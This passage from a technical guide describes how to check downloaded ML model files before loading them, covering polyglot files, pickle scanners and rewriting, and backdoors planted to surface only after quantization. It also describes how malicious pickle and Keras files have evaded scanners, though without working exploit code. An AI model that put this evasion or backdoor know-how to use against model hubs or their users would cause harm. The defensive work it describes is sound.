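| Conversion to 16-bit GGUF | Person converting | Exact source revision and hashes, converter version, output hash |
| Quantization | Person quantizing | Hash of the 16-bit file, type of every tensor, hash of the importance matrix, program version, compiler settings and processor type, output hash |
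| Local changes | Company using the model | Hash of the quantized file, description of the change, output hash |

Each record includes the hash of the previous step's output, so a recipient can follow the chain back to the developer. The conversion in the second row can be repeated exactly. Liu and Tsai reproduced one model's published 16-bit GGUF file byte for byte from the original files at a recorded revision. ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle* proposes keeping such records together as the model moves from its developer to a hub and on to a company's systems.

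Most users won't repeat a quantization, so Liu and Tsai suggest that independent groups do so and publish signed results in a public log. This would expose tampering during quantization, but not a backdoor that the developer built into the original weights to appear only after quantization, because an honest repetition would reproduce it.

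## Checking a model file before loading it

Few models on open hubs come with a digital signature, and a signed file can still be a polyglot (a file that is valid in more than one format). Recipients therefore have to check the file itself. Every checking program reads data an attacker may have written, so the simplest programs should run first and the model's real loader last.

### The procedure

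1. Quarantine the download. Put the exact revision in a folder on a machine without passwords or access tokens, and switch off anything that opens files automatically. This has to come first because even a preview program parses the file. Stop if the release contains a type of file the company doesn't accept.
2. Verify the manifest. Hashing treats a file as a plain row of bytes, so this step doesn't expose a model parser to an attack. Stop if a hash differs, a file is missing or extra, or a required signature is absent. If the model has no manifest, record the hashes anyway to confirm later that the server loads the files that passed.
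3. Identify the format from the content. The company should decide beforehand which format it expects. This step comes before validation because each format needs its own validator. Stop if the content doesn't match the expected format or the file's extension.
4. Test for a second valid format. The validator and the scanner both treat the file as the format found in step 3, so neither would examine another model inside it. Stop if there is a second format, even if both models look harmless.
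5. Validate the file against the strict rules for its format. A scanner can miss part of a malformed file, so validation comes before scanning. Stop at the first broken rule.
6. Scan the release if it could contain code. This applies to pickles, Lambda layers, custom operators and Python files, and a person should read the chat template. A safetensors file doesn't need this step. Stop if the scanner reports a danger, ends with an error or doesn't support the format.
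7. Load the model in an isolated process with few privileges and no network, and test its answers. This is the first step that could run code the others missed. Stop if the process tries to start another program, open a connection or read files outside its folder.

A file that fails should stay in quarantine until someone has found the cause. Trying a more lenient loader instead would defeat the purpose of the procedure.

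### Testing for a second format

To test for a ZIP archive, a program can search the last 65,557 bytes of a file for the four bytes that open an end record. In random data, those bytes appear there by chance in about one file in 65,500. Searching the whole file would be much less useful, because 140 GB of random data contains any given four bytes about 33 times. When the program finds a match, it should try to read the archive's table of contents to confirm it. The program should also look for HDF5's signature at each permitted offset, and test for every other format that the company's software can load.

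Some legitimate files match more than one description. A TorchScript v1.4 archive contains data.pkl, the file that identifies PyTorch v1.3. The checker therefore needs a list of the combinations that ordinary files produce, and should reject any other combination.

General security products have done badly at finding polyglots. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 test in which four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files, each valid as both a JPEG image and a Java program archive. The researchers suspect that the products identified the files as images and never examined the Java code.

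They also describe a demonstration in which a victim digitally signs a PDF requesting a bank transfer. The same file is also a valid TIFF image showing a larger amount. The attacker changes only the file's extension, so the signature remains valid, but the bank's computer opens the file as the image. A manifest would expose this trick because it records file names as well as hashes.

Koch and colleagues searched public reports of cyberattacks and found 15 attack chains that used polyglots, along with 30 distinct files. They then wrote a program that combines harmless files in the same ways, and used files in 13 common formats from GitHub to make 32 kinds of polyglot. They trained PolyConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, on about 1.15 million polyglots and 25,000 ordinary files, and tested it on 213,109 polyglots and 9,975 ordinary files.

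PolyConv had a reported F1 score of 99.20 percent for telling polyglots from ordinary files, compared with 93.32 percent for the best existing tool. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of polyglots found. For naming every format in a file, a second version of PolyConv scored 99.47 percent, compared with 83.74 percent for the best existing tool.

The scores for telling polyglots from ordinary files are less impressive than they look, because about 96 percent of the test files were polyglots. A program that called every file a polyglot would score 97.7 percent, higher than every existing tool except PolyConv. Even PolyConv's score is a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise on a hub, where nearly all files are ordinary.

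PolyConv is also poorly suited to model files. Its training data included ZIP archives but no model formats. It can read only a limited number of bytes, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could hide the second format beyond that limit. A company that loads only three or four formats will probably get better results by testing for each one directly.

### When the checker and the loader use different parsers

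A clean result applies only to what the checker's parser read, and a server with a different parser may load different content from the same file. This is the main weakness of checking a file before loading it, and better rules in the checker can't remove it.

One remedy is to check and load the file with the same parser, using the same version and settings. Ideally, the loading program checks the file itself and passes on the tensors it has parsed, so that nothing reads the file a second time. This works well for a company with one server program. But many companies test a model in Python and then run it in a C++ program, which has its own parser. Any mistake in a shared parser also affects the check, so if the parser accepts overlapping tensors, the check won't detect them.

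The other remedy is to rewrite the file in a canonical form, which allows only one way to store any given content, and to load only the rewritten copy. For a weights file, this takes four steps:

1. A strict parser reads the original in isolation and produces a list of tensors, with the name, number type, shape and values of each.
2. The program compares this list with the tensors that the architecture needs.
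3. It writes a new file from the list alone, with the tensors in a fixed order and no gaps between them. It doesn't copy any bytes it hasn't interpreted.
4. The company hashes and signs the new file, and sets its servers to refuse any model without its signature.

As with any conversion, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file, so the company has to verify that signature before rewriting.

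### What rewriting removes and keeps

Rewriting a model file removes header fields that the parser doesn't recognise, unused space between tensors, and data after the last tensor. It also replaces a header length chosen to imitate another format's magic signature, because the rewriting program calculates the length itself.

Rewriting the file also removes duplicate names. The new file contains only the entry that the parser kept, so every server loads the same numbers, but the publisher may have intended the other entry. The validator should therefore reject a file with duplicate names before the rewriting program runs.

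Rewriting the file doesn't change the weights, so any backdoor in them survives, as does data hidden in the last bits of the numbers. If a tensor contains a ZIP archive, the new file will contain it too, so the company should repeat the test for a second format on the rewritten copy. Rewriting an ONNX file also keeps every operator in the graph, including those of any graph backdoor.

Koch and colleagues tested rewriting on images with ImSan, a program that opens an image using Pillow, a Python image library, and saves only the data needed to display it. They ran it on 392 randomly chosen image polyglots and confirmed by hand that it had removed the second format from all of them. They recommend running such a program in isolation because Pillow has had vulnerabilities, including two reported in 2022. A program that rewrites models should also be isolated, since it has to parse the original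 file, which may be malicious.

### Rebuilding pickle files

Security companies use the term "content disarm and reconstruction" for treating every file as hostile and rebuilding it from the parts a program recognises. This is difficult with pickle files because a parser has to follow the file's instructions to determine what the file contains.

*Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) presents a pickle reader that examines each function call and its arguments, then allows or blocks the call according to rules the user has chosen. Earlier restricted readers reject the whole file when they reach a forbidden import. This reader can skip a blocked call and continue, so it sometimes recovers the harmless parts, which it saves as a new pickle or safetensors file.

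They compared it with two earlier restricted readers on 129 ordinary PyTorch models and 61 malicious files that Zhao and colleagues had found on Hugging Face. The tests ran in an isolated virtual machine without administrator rights.

| Test | Gilkarov and Dubin's reader | Earlier readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models loaded | 129 of 129 | 129 of 129 |
| Malicious files blocked | 61 of 61 | 61 of 61 |
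| Malicious pickles partly recovered | 9 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Malicious PyTorch files partly recovered | 10 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

The perfect blocking rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Gilkarov and Dubin say that blocking depends entirely on the rules, and all 61 files came from an existing collection, so nobody had designed them to get past these rules. The experiment also covered only code. The full design includes a step to destroy data hidden in the weights, but they did not evaluate it here, and they left backdoors out.

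Recovering part of a malicious file has little value for most users, because the weights still come from the attacker. A company should reject any file in which the reader blocked a call. The rebuilt copy is more useful when the reader blocked nothing, because it lets the company stop using pickle for that model.

### Converting pickle to safetensors

Converting a model from pickle to safetensors is also a form of rewriting, but the converter has to load the pickle first, which may run malicious code. The conversion script that Dahlgren and colleagues examined in the 2023 audit loaded pickles without restriction. Its documentation correctly described the new file as safe from arbitrary code but didn't warn users about the risk of converting.

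The auditors could not rate the severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. They recommended turning on weights_only or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, which help a person who reads them but not an automatic service.

The attack by Janus and colleagues on Hugging Face's conversion service could also overwrite the bot's program in memory. Someone who later submitted a clean PyTorch model could then receive an altered one as a valid safetensors file.

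A company should therefore convert each model in a new virtual machine without network access or credentials, and delete the machine afterwards. This protects other models and the company's systems, but malicious code could still change the weights of the model it came with. Turning on weights_only makes this much harder, though it doesn't work for every file. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4 percent) had a model that PyTorch's restricted reader would not load. Those 219 were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. The text-analysis library Flair turned the restriction off in its loading function to keep its models working.

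PickleBall is a more flexible restricted reader. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which classes and functions a harmless model needs, and allows only those. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless ones and blocked all the malicious ones. Loading took about 2.6 percent longer. An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine the permitted functions. Some users would also be tempted to turn PickleBall off, because about one in five harmless models didn't load.

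### What scanners miss

Most pickle scanners list the functions a file imports and compare them with a list of dangerous or permitted names. Fickling goes further by following the pickle's instructions in its own imitation of Python's pickle machine. Trail of Bits explains that this is safe even with a malicious file because Fickling never runs the functions the file calls. A rating of "likely unsafe" doesn't necessarily mean that a file is malicious, since Gilkarov and Dubin found that Fickling gave this rating to ordinary PyTorch models.

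Other scanners load the model in a sandbox and record what it does. One of them, ModelTracer, found 14 malicious models among 12,793. This method can catch dangerous behavior whatever the functions are named, but it takes longer and can miss code that stays inactive during the test.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways past these scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 routes through which Python libraries can load a pickle. The best scanner in the study, Protect AI's online service, covered only three, at least some of them only partly. The study also found that one kind of error could get a malicious file past every scanner it tested, so a scan that ends with an error should count as a failed check.

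In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested three new attacks on ten scanners and four model hubs. The most successful had a 63 percent evasion rate across the scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted reader, which the researchers believe no earlier attack had done. Broadly, the attack works because the scanners trust approved functions by name without checking that the code behind the name is genuine. It appears to need altered library code on the victim's machine as well as the model file. Loading models in a clean environment with fixed library versions, and copying only the expected files into it, should therefore make the attack much harder.

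Scanner developers respond to published attacks. Pradhan and colleagues report that six of eight scanners recognised a sample of PickleCloak, the attack from *The Art of Hide and Seek*. But this doesn't protect users until somebody publishes the attack and the developers update their scanners.

A scanner can also skip a file. Qin and colleagues compared their own scanner with ModelScan, Picklescan and Fickling, and measured coverage separately from false alarms and missed attacks. Users reading a scan report should likewise check which files were scanned, because a file the scanner couldn't process has not passed.

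Digregorio and colleagues showed how this can go wrong on Hugging Face. With the company's permission, they uploaded undisguised demonstration files for the Keras and Skops flaws described earlier, several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one or none. The table leaves out ClamAV, a general antivirus program that found no issue in any file, and Picklescan, which labelled every file "not a pickle".

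| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras HDF5, CVE-2025-9905 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle named .skops, CVE-2025-54886 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
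| .keras, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face uses the most severe scanner result as its final label. This helped with CVE-2025-1550, which only Protect AI caught, but it also gave the label "Unsafe" to a model with a harmless Lambda layer. The worst results were for the two genuine Skops files. None of the scanners supported the format, so the hub labelled both attacks "Safe", when a label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate.

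These labels influence people. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of the 53 experienced participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files. A scanner warning is a good reason to hold a file back, but a clean result should never replace the other steps.

### Two files through the procedure

Suppose a company downloads two safetensors files from publishers it doesn't know. The first is an ordinary model with an eight-byte length field, a 20,472-byte header and 500,000,000 bytes of tensor data, for a total of 500,020,480 bytes. The second contains the same model, but an attacker has appended a 3,000,000-byte .keras archive containing a different model. The attacker also wrote the manifest, so its hashes match the file.

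| Step | Clean file | File with an archive appended |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | 500,020,480 bytes | 503,020,480 bytes |
| 2. Manifest | Matches | Matches |
| 3. Format | safetensors | safetensors |
| 4. Second format | None | .keras, so the company rejects the file |
| 5. Validation | Passes | Not reached |
| 6. Scan | Not needed | Not reached |
| 7. Isolated loading | Works as expected | Not reached |

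Both files pass step 3 because they begin with the same valid header. In step 4, the checker finds a ZIP end record near the end of the second file. It follows the record to the archive's table of contents, where config.json shows that the archive is a Keras model.

If the company skips step 4, a strict validator still catches the file, because 8, 20,472 and 500,000,000 add up to three million bytes less than the file's actual size. But a lenient validator, such as the safetensors library before the audit, accepts the extra data. The company then skips the scan because safetensors files can't contain code, and the model works normally in the isolated test. Later, another of the company's programs recognises the archive and loads the file as a .keras model. That program runs a model nobody has checked, and an outdated version of Keras might also run code from it.

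Rewriting the file would have prevented this, because the new file would contain only a header and the 500,000,000 bytes of tensor data. But an archive hidden inside the last tensor would have passed step 5 and survived rewriting. Only the test for a second format would have caught it, unless the damaged weights noticeably affected the model's answers in step 7.
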